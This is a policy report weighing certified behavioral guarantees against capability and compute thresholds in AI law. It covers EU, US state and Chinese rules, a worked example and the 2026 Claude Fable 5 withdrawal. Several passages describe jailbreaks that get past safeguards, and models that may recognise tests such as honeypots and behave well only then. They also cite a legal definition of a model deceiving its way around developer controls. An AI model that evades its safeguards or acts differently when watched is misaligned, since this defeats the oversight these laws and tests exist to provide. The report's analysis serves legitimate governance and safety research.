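# Can certified behavioral guarantees replace capability-based restrictions in AI law?

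## What is the difference between restricting what a model can do and certifying what it will do?

Lawmakers have often based legal duties for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, on what a model can do, or on a rough proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it. A capability-based restriction is a legal limit or duty that applies because of what a model can do, whatever it usually does. Under a different approach, regulators would let a developer release a model, or let a hospital use one, once somebody had vouched for how it will behave. This approach would rely on a behavioral guarantee, which is a stated claim about what a model or system will or will not do, under stated conditions and with stated evidence. A certificate is a behavioral guarantee that a party other than the developer has checked and issued, with a scope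 and an expiry.

Whether certificates could replace capability-based restrictions is partly a question of evidence and partly one of law. A more basic question is what exactly the restriction or certificate applies to.

### The model and the product around it

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers adjusted during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent distinction between a "model" and a "system". They proposed defining a model as the trained parameters and the architecture (the layout of the network), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A chatbot is a system in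 this sense, and so is a coding assistant with access to a company's files.

Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the boundary between a model and the system built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developers because system-level components had elicited the behavior. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but a fix to the system can leave the model unchanged, and the data may still be in the weights.

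The same holds for many safeguards, which are the training, filters and access rules that keep a model from using or revealing a dangerous capability. Filters and access rules are part of the system. Training a model to refuse certain requests does change its weights, but a jailbreak, an input that gets past the model's safeguards, can often expose the capability again. So can fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model and costs little. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change, the user decides whether to keep the filter.

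### The two claims, written out

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of how well existing tests fit European rules, treats capabilities as independent of context and contrasts them with propensities, meaning what a model is likely to do. The two definitions pull apart on whether conditions matter. An explicit budget settles most of the disagreement:

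- **Capability:** a model M has a capability if some method of elicitation, costing no more than a budget B, gets M to reach performance t on the task.

Elicitation is the effort, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out the most a model can do. The budget covers money, time, skill and access to the weights. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) think that practitioners already work with something close to this idea: a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds. They count prompts and filters among the conditions, so a new filter changes the model's performance but not its capability. They add that the success must not be a coincidence. If a model is told to answer 57 to everything and is then asked for 23 plus 34, its correct answer is no evidence that it can do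 arithmetic.

A capability claim that omits the elicitation method is hard to use. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, calls it a claim about a testing configuration. The paper cites work by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain tasks than differences between model versions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for advanced models must use elicitation that matches what potential misusers could manage.

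A behavioral guarantee has a different form. It needs a specification, the exact statement of allowed and forbidden behavior, and it comes in an absolute and a statistical version:

- **Absolute guarantee:** for every input in a domain D, the system's output stays within an allowed set S.
- **Statistical guarantee:** when inputs come from a probability distribution P, the chance of an output outside S is at most e, with confidence 1 − d.

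The confidence level describes the test. If a tester repeated the whole procedure many times, at most a share d of the repetitions would produce a false bound. Both versions of the guarantee describe a fixed system. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so an absolute guarantee must also cover every output the system could give to the same input.

### Why "it can" is easier to show than "it cannot"

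A tester can establish that a model has a capability by finding one method that works and repeating it often enough to rule out luck. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, a single success may be worrying enough. To establish that a model lacks the capability, a tester would have to know that every method within the budget fails, and nobody has a list of every method.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. In their best example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error, in a software security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt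 and 100 percent with several. A regulator who had treated 5 percent as an upper bound would have been wrong by a factor of twenty, though no one had changed the model's weights.

Claims about good behavior face the same difficulty. Barnett and Thiergart discuss "honeypots", test situations in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. A model that takes the bait has shown that it misbehaves. A model that leaves it alone may be well behaved, or it may have recognized the test. One bad output refutes an absolute guarantee outright, while a thousand good ones don't prove it. (A statistical guarantee can survive some bad outputs, since it allows for them.)

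"It cannot" is a claim about every method within the budget, including fine-tuning if the budget allows it. "It will not" covers every input in D but no others, and it assumes the system stays unchanged. A guarantee that a locked-down service will not do something might therefore be sound even though the model inside it has the capability. This advantage shrinks as D grows. Once D includes anything a determined attacker might type, certifying the service is about as hard as showing that no prompt will elicit the capability.

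Negative capability claims still have some value. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart write that such a claim has to assume that the testers have thought of every relevant route to harm, that their test tasks adequately represent the dangerous ones, and that their elicitation was good enough. They think these assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people, because testers then only have to outdo the attackers, and a developer can help by giving them versions of the model without safety training. For a model that might act harmfully on its own, they see no clear way to defend the assumption about elicitation, because the model might have abilities that no tester knows how to bring out.

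A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Applying it requires no evidence about a model's capabilities or behavior. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), Article 51 of the EU AI Act classes general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" as models with systemic risk, and Article 55 places extra duties on their providers. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer can count these operations without testing the model.

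The threshold only roughly identifies the models it is meant to cover. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code for complying with the Act, was drafted on the assumption that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The independent experts who led the drafting warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, most of them far from the frontier. It can also miss capable models, since better tools and further training can raise a small model to the level of a much larger one.

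### Three kinds of certificate

The strongest certificate would rest on a mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three ingredients: a safety specification, a "world model" that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification for all inputs, relative to that world model. If the world model omits something important or the specification is faulty, the proof remains valid but the system may still do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates verification, showing that a system meets its specification, from validation, showing that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Proof provides only verification, and how far it can be applied to large models is a separate question.

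A statistical bound is weaker, but testers can seek one without seeing inside the model. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-stage version. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate will cover. Testers then compute an upper bound on the system's failure rate and compare it with the authority's limit. This division of labor is sensible because how much failure society should accept is a political judgment, while measuring the failure rate is an engineering job. Their method leaves out deliberate attacks, which are a large part of the worry with frontier models. It treats failures as natural, random events, as aviation engineers do.

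The weakest kind is an audit of the developer's process. An auditor might confirm that a company took the steps described in the European Commission chapter: writing a safety framework, assessing the risks before release, adding protections where it judged the risks unacceptable, and reporting to the EU's AI Office. This is useful information, but a company can follow every step and still release a model that behaves badly. A process audit therefore supports a behavioral guarantee only indirectly and is no substitute for a measured failure rate.

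Any certificate is useful only if a reader can tell what it covers. The underlying rule in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) is to substantiate the claim, then limit reliance to what the evidence supports. In practice, the issuer has to write down at least the following:

| | Proof | Statistical bound | Process audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Inputs D, allowed outputs S, and the world model | D, S, the distribution P, the rate e and the confidence 1 − d | Procedures and period that the auditor examined |
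| **Version** | Exact weights and every other component in the proof | Exact weights, filters, prompts and tools under test | Models to which the developer applied the procedures |
| **Conditions** | Assumptions about users and surroundings | Who has access, through what interface, with what monitoring | Records and staff that the auditor could reach |
| **Issuer** | Who wrote the specification and who checked the proof | Who set e, who drew the sample and who ran the tests | Who did the audit and who paid for it |
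| **Expiry** | Any change to the system or to the assumed surroundings | A date, a new version, or a shift in use away from P | A date, or a change in the procedures |

Specifying which version a certificate covers may be the most demanding requirement in practice. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that adjusting a model's weights alone cannot certify behavior that depends on context, because training cannot cover every user, task and setting in advance. They propose adding a controller that monitors and corrects the model while it runs. If they are right, a certificate usually has to cover a whole system, and it should be reviewed when any part of that system changes.

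### What a certificate would replace

"Replace" can mean at least three things here, and a certificate good enough for one may be far too weak for another.

A certificate could replace the trigger for legal duties. A developer whose model crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would avoid some or all of the extra obligations by showing that the model behaves acceptably. If the certificate proved wrong, the regulator could reimpose the duties, but some information might have gone unreported in the meantime.

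A certificate could instead replace a ban or a limit on release. Amo Alonso and Pavone recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made a leading AI developer switch off two of its main models because of signs that a jailbreak might work on them. To replace an order like that, a certificate would have to satisfy officials that the models could stay available. Mistakes do more harm in this role, and once a model's weights have been openly released, nobody can recall the copies. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development unless the developer can justify the assumptions behind its safety tests.

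A certificate could instead replace liability after harm, so that a developer with one would owe injured people less, or nothing. Levy and Perl expect an official failure probability to directly affect civil liability, though they want their scheme to shift accountability toward developers. A court could treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care without treating it as a complete defense. If it were a complete defense, victims would bear the losses from the certifier's errors.

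Some supporters of certification don't want it to replace regulation. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes three layers: regulation sets the legal minimum, standards turn that minimum into technical requirements, and independent certifiers check products against the standards. On that view, a certificate shows compliance, and the law still has to specify which models need one.

### One model under both approaches

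To see how the approaches differ, suppose a company trains a model, Lantern, that is good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could exploit. Security teams want to use it to repair their own programs. Attackers want it too, and Bengio and colleagues note that capabilities useful for defense in cybersecurity may also speed up attacks.

Under a capability-based restriction, the regulator sets a threshold for what a model can be made to do. For example, a developer must guard a model's weights and sell access only to vetted customers if anyone spending up to $50,000 on elicitation can get the model to write working attacks for at least half of 200 test flaws. Testers first try plain prompts on a model called Lantern, and it succeeds on 12 flaws, or 6 percent. When they let it run code, use a debugger and try again after mistakes, it succeeds on 124, or 62 percent,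 for well under $50,000. The duties therefore apply, even though Lantern's public chat service refuses such requests. If the testers had stopped at plain prompts, the model would have passed as harmless. The restriction also affects honest customers, who now have to wait for vetting.

Under the behavioral approach, the company applies for a certificate for the chat service. The specification allows the service to provide a working attack only against software that the customer has shown it controls. This already depends on an account check, because the same code can help an owner or a thief and the text alone doesn't show which one is asking. A certifier tests the service on 3,000 requests drawn at random from a distribution meant to match real use and finds no violations. That result supports a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The company gets a six-month certificate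 and may sell to the public.

The bound may be sound and still provide little reassurance. At a million requests a day, it allows up to 1,000 violations daily. Attackers also search for requests that cause violations and reuse them, rather than drawing requests at random. And if someone steals Lantern's weights, they get the model without the filter, the account check, or anything else the certifier tested.

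## Which AI laws depend on capability, which already test behavior, and how good are their measures?

As of December 2026, most laws on frontier models use capability, or training compute as a proxy for it, to decide which companies must test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents. Hardly any use it to keep a model off the market. The European Union has also written laws based on behavior, for AI in products such as medical devices and in uses such as hiring. Chinese regulators already make chatbot providers show that their services answer the questions they should and refuse the ones they shouldn't.

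### The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act makes capability the legal test for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. Exceeding the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can also meet the test if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The rules can therefore cover a model below the threshold, and the Commission can designate one on grounds such as its number of users or its access to tools.

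A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the duties apply. In principle, a developer could submit a certificate as part of this argument, so the Act already provides a limited way for behavioral evidence to override the compute trigger. The article doesn't specify whether a safeguard counts as a characteristic of the model.

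The duties themselves are mostly to test models and manage risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

Many of the large developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice to meet these duties. Its safety chapter has them examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Each company sets its own tiers of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do, and promises to release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. That is a real commitment to hold back a dangerous model, but the company itself judges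 what is acceptable. Following the code also gives less legal protection than following an official technical standard. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July, and its preamble notes that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity.

Providers do not need the European Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model, but under the Commission's *Article 93*, it may later request that they restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the most extreme of the EU AI Office's options, after demands for information, access to the model and changes to its safeguards. The office has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, so it has little enforcement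 record to judge.

### The European Union's rules for uses and products

The Act regulates a second group of systems according to their intended use. A simple program that ranks job applicants is "high-risk", even though a much more capable chatbot may not be. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets legal requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness, resistance to attack and human oversight. Because the assessment concerns how a particular system behaves in a stated role, it is the closest thing the EU has to a behavioral guarantee.

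The assessment often falls short of a certificate, because the provider can carry it out itself. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act, the European Union currently provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product follows that product's procedure, which may or may not involve an outside body.

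None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems that public authorities were already using have until August 2030. According to Cooley, the main reason for the first delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The comparison is imperfect because those duties also needed a code of practice, which came late. Still, a behavioral rule needs more preparation than a compute threshold, which can take effect with only a number in a statute. Somebody has to define good behavior and decide how to measure it, and in Europe that work has already delayed the rules for the listed uses by more than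 a year.

The Omnibus also created a ban that combines capability with behavior. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market such a system if it is meant for this, or if its design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible and it lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it.

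In the second case, a provider can keep a capable system on the market by controlling how it behaves. The European Union states in the preamble that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. It expects safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, to "demonstrably" prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways. It doesn't require a certificate or set a maximum failure rate, so a court or regulator will have to decide case by case how many failures to allow.

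### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws on frontier models have nearly the same design. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model on release, and tell the state about serious incidents.

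The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to California's law. The amendments replaced the prohibition with transparency requirements, and the amended act applies from January 2027.

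Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as largely modeled on the other two. Its main new requirement is an annual outside audit starting in 2028, which no other state requires, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate these models across the country.

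The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that the Senate sent to the House, shows how little of this kind of law directly restricts models. The act uses compute to determine who is covered. Each covered company then defines its own thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, tests for them, and describes its precautions. One provision resembles a licensing rule. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement contains the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and nothing about what the model can do or how it behaves. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

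Behavior also enters the law through incident reporting and the enforcement of developers' own safety frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly counts it as a critical safety incident if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report the incident within 72 hours. Under the same text, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state can therefore enforce a behavioral guarantee that a company writes into its framework, although a company can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less.

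At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 and export controls on models rely on the president's powers, and Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier models.

### China's test of a chatbot's answers

China has gone furthest in making behavior a condition of release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can ask for changes before they accept a filing, so in practice acceptance works as a permit.

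A technical document called TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in early 2024, explains what the assessment should contain. The provider builds three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each, and scores the service's answers:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent pass |
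| Does the service refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

The first bank must cover 31 risks, including discrimination, infringement of people's rights, content that violates "core socialist values", and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider must apply the 90 percent rule three times, once each with human reviewers, keyword searches and automatic classifiers. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach and has applied since 1 November 2025.

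The third test prevents a service from passing by refusing nearly everything. The provider has to show that its filter can tell an acceptable question about Chinese history or politics from a forbidden one. Any behavioral certificate would need a similar test, or it would reward systems that are safe only because they do little that is useful.

The scores are weak evidence, though. A service passes the first test with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, which shows with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 12 percent. That figure applies only to questions like those in the bank, which the provider wrote, not to ordinary use or jailbreaks. The regulator's own questioning of the service partly makes up for this, but the standard's pass marks don't reflect that questioning.

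The Chinese rules also show how much a behavioral test depends on who decides which answers are acceptable. Here the state decided, and it put political conformity first. The rules encourage providers to consider longer-term dangers, such as models that help people make biological weapons, but set no required pass rate for them. A service could therefore meet every required rate even if its model had a dangerous capability. A developer that keeps a very capable model for its own use doesn't have to take the test.

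### What capability triggers and what it forbids

| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Who checks | Can it block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The developer, then the EU AI Office | Not in advance. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
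| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Intended use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Conformity assessment | The provider, or an outside body for biometrics and some products | Yes |
| EU ban on intimate images without consent and child abuse material | Purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | Prevent the output reliably | The provider, then public authorities | Yes |
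| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on models and incidents | The developer, then state officials | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Much as in California | The developer, then state officials | Not because of what a model can do |
| Illinois act (phased in from January 2027) | As in California | Much as in California, with an annual audit from 2028 | The developer, an auditor and state officials | Only for a missing company disclosure |
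| China's generative AI rules | Public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people | Test the answers and file with the regulator | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator | Yes, in practice |

In all these laws, the rules that can stop a product before its release depend on its use, audience or output. The rules that depend on general capability or compute allow the release but add duties. No law in the table forbids a company from having a model with a particular capability. The closest to a prohibition is the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model, which depends on a judgment about that model's risks.

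In Europe and the three states, certification would mostly free developers from testing, planning and reporting, although its supporters sometimes argue as though it would free good models from a ban. Those duties produce much of the evidence that a certifier would need to issue a certificate and that a regulator would need to notice that one had failed. The case for exempting a certified model from them is therefore weaker than the case for lifting a ban would be. It would be stronger if certification gave officials the same information in another form.

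### Why training compute is a loose measure

Because so many duties depend on compute, it matters how well compute tracks capability. For today's language models, a common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a word or a piece of one) and D is the number of tokens it processes in training.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, includes DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B among its examples of frontier models. R1's base model uses about 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. QwQ-32B has some 32.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴. Later training added to these totals, but probably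 not enough to triple them. Both models therefore used well under the EU's compute threshold and less than a twentieth of the one California enacted three months after the report. A developer can thus get close to the frontier without triggering the duties that lawmakers designed for frontier models, though this doesn't show that either model posed a catastrophic risk.

One reason is that better training methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace has continued, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both thresholds.

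Distillation is a second way around compute thresholds. A developer uses a strong model's outputs to train a smaller one, which picks up some of the strong model's abilities without repeating its training. In January 2025 DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with DeepSeek's R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 63.6 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. The fine-tuning added very little to the smaller model's compute. New York's 2025 bill addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The Illinois General Assembly's definition counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but doesn't mention compute used for a teacher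 model.

The third reason is computation at inference, meaning the computation a model uses when it answers. The simplest version is to let it try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 5 percent, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 92 percent. The user still has to recognize the success, but this is easy for some dangerous tasks, such as testing whether an attack program breaks into a machine. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the formula usually overstates the chance of success. Still, repeated attempts can raise that chance a lot, and the training figure doesn't reflect the increase.

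In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers retries, longer reasoning, and software that gives a model tools and memory. He found that the compute thresholds in EU law and a since-revoked American executive order don't account for any of these, and neither does the British code of practice. In his illustration, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ when the model can compensate at inference. These figures aren't measurements, and the true reduction surely varies by task. But he seems right to conclude that a training threshold is a useful first screen for models that may be dangerous, though it provides little information about what people do with a model once it exists.

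### Why capability tests come out too low

The natural answer to a poor proxy is to measure capability directly. The EU Act already allows for this, and the state laws expect developers to do it. The difficulty is the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the score that testers get and the best score that anyone could get within the budget B:

gap(B) = best score reachable within B − score in the test

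In the software security case that Barnett and Thiergart describe, the gap was 95 percentage points. Such gains are often cheap. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving a trained model, such as giving it tools or better prompts. They estimated that most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning, where needed, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

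A test can also overstate what a model can do. A high score on written questions about viruses doesn't show that the model could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, or that the beginner would succeed. More effort at elicitation won't correct this, because the fault is in the choice of task.

Regulators could allow for the gap with a safety margin. Suppose they consider a model dangerous if it can exploit half of the 200 flaws in a test, and they expect better methods to multiply early scores by five. They would then apply the duties to models that score at least 10 percent. If they instead assumed the twentyfold increase in Barnett and Thiergart's example, the threshold would drop to 2.5 percent, or five flaws. That lower threshold would have caught Lantern, which exploited 12 flaws with plain prompts, but also many ordinary coding assistants that never get much better. With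 a margin that wide, a capability test is a rough screen with the same weakness as the compute threshold, and it costs more.

The law also gives some developers a reason to use weak tests. The Illinois text has a large developer describe how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, but it specifies no budget or minimum effort. A company could adopt weak tests, run them faithfully, find little, and owe few precautions under its own framework. The rule against false statements would be a limited remedy because it exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. The EU asks for more. Its Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and its code ties elicitation to what likely misusers could manage. But the AI Office might not be able to tell strong elicitation from weak, and it would probably have to run some of the tests itself or pay experts to do so.

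Time widens the gap as well. A developer tests a model around its release, while users go on finding better prompts and writing better tools for years. The Illinois text asks for a new report when a company deploys a substantially modified version of a model. If an outsider publishes a tool that doubles what the old version can do, the developer has modified nothing. (The EU likewise doesn't automatically treat everyone who fine-tunes a model as its provider, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.)

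### How a fixed number ages

The EU's threshold reflects the technology of 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a leading training run in December 2026 would use 64 times as much compute as one in December 2023. The threshold once covered only a few of the most advanced models, but it now covers many that are far behind the leaders. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

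The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the statute. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. *EU commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk. The threshold in force at the end of July was still 10²⁵.

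Frontier training runs are getting bigger, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Reaching a given capability also takes less and less compute, so the threshold misses more and more models that can do what worried lawmakers. Raising it to 10²⁶, as some researchers have proposed, would correct the first error but make the second worse. Which error matters more depends on what the rule is for. If it's meant to follow the few companies at the frontier, where new dangers are likely to appear first, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If it's meant to control a particular capability, such as help with biological weapons, the threshold should fall over time, until it covers so many small developers that compute stops being a practical trigger.

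California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. Bommasani and colleagues had advised lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric itself as well as update its value.

### The case for counting compute anyway

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults, but they argue that every alternative is harder to apply and that a trigger doesn't need to measure danger accurately. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

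One advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, because it chooses the size of the model and the training data in advance. The EU's two-week notice period relies on this, since it can start once a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. Capability tests need at least a partly trained model, and certification needs a more or less finished product. If a regulator wants to check that a company has secured its weights against theft before they are worth stealing, only a measure like compute is available early enough.

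Counting training operations also takes little effort and is fairly objective. Two competent engineers with the same training records should arrive at similar totals, whereas two teams of testers may disagree widely about what a model can do. A model might show less ability on a test it detects, but it can't change the number of operations used to train it. The rule also exempts most of the industry. A small company that builds a customer service tool on somebody else's model can usually tell at once that the frontier rules don't apply to it.

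In his paper on hardware, Ansari adds that training runs are easy to notice because they need large numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict access to the chips, and cloud companies already keep billing records that show how much computing each customer used. In one set of experiments, automatic classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, although nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work.

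Regulators make little use of this advantage. Ansari found that neither the EU rules nor the earlier American ones included an independent technical way to check the compute totals that developers report. A company that splits a run between several data centers, or omits some later training from the count, might stay under the threshold unnoticed. Governments could fix this enforcement problem with tools that partly exist. The loose link between compute and capability is harder to fix because it results from progress in the field.

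How much a threshold's errors matter depends on what the threshold decides. A company that is wrongly included has to write an unnecessary safety framework and some unnecessary reports. If a company is wrongly left out, officials lose information, though the EU can still designate its model by other means. Those errors are tolerable when the rule decides whom to look at. If lawmakers used the same threshold to decide who may release a model, wrongly including a company would keep harmless products from the public, and wrongly leaving one out would allow the release of a dangerous model with no further check.

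## What did the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 show?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models. It lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a filter but left the underlying model's capabilities unchanged. The episode is the closest so far to a real test of whether controls on behavior can replace a restriction on capability, but the test is imperfect because the government never published the standard it was applying.

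### One model in two forms

Anthropic had been limiting access to its best models since April because they were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in a program called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released a successor in two forms, Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for everyone else. Anthropic said both were the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5.

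Fable's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect likely misuse. If a request seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to distill the model, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic also kept all traffic for 30 days to study attacks that got through.

Anthropic had a fair amount of evidence that the classifiers worked. In one test, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody tried to evade them. In a separate bug bounty, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said at launch that it probably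 couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

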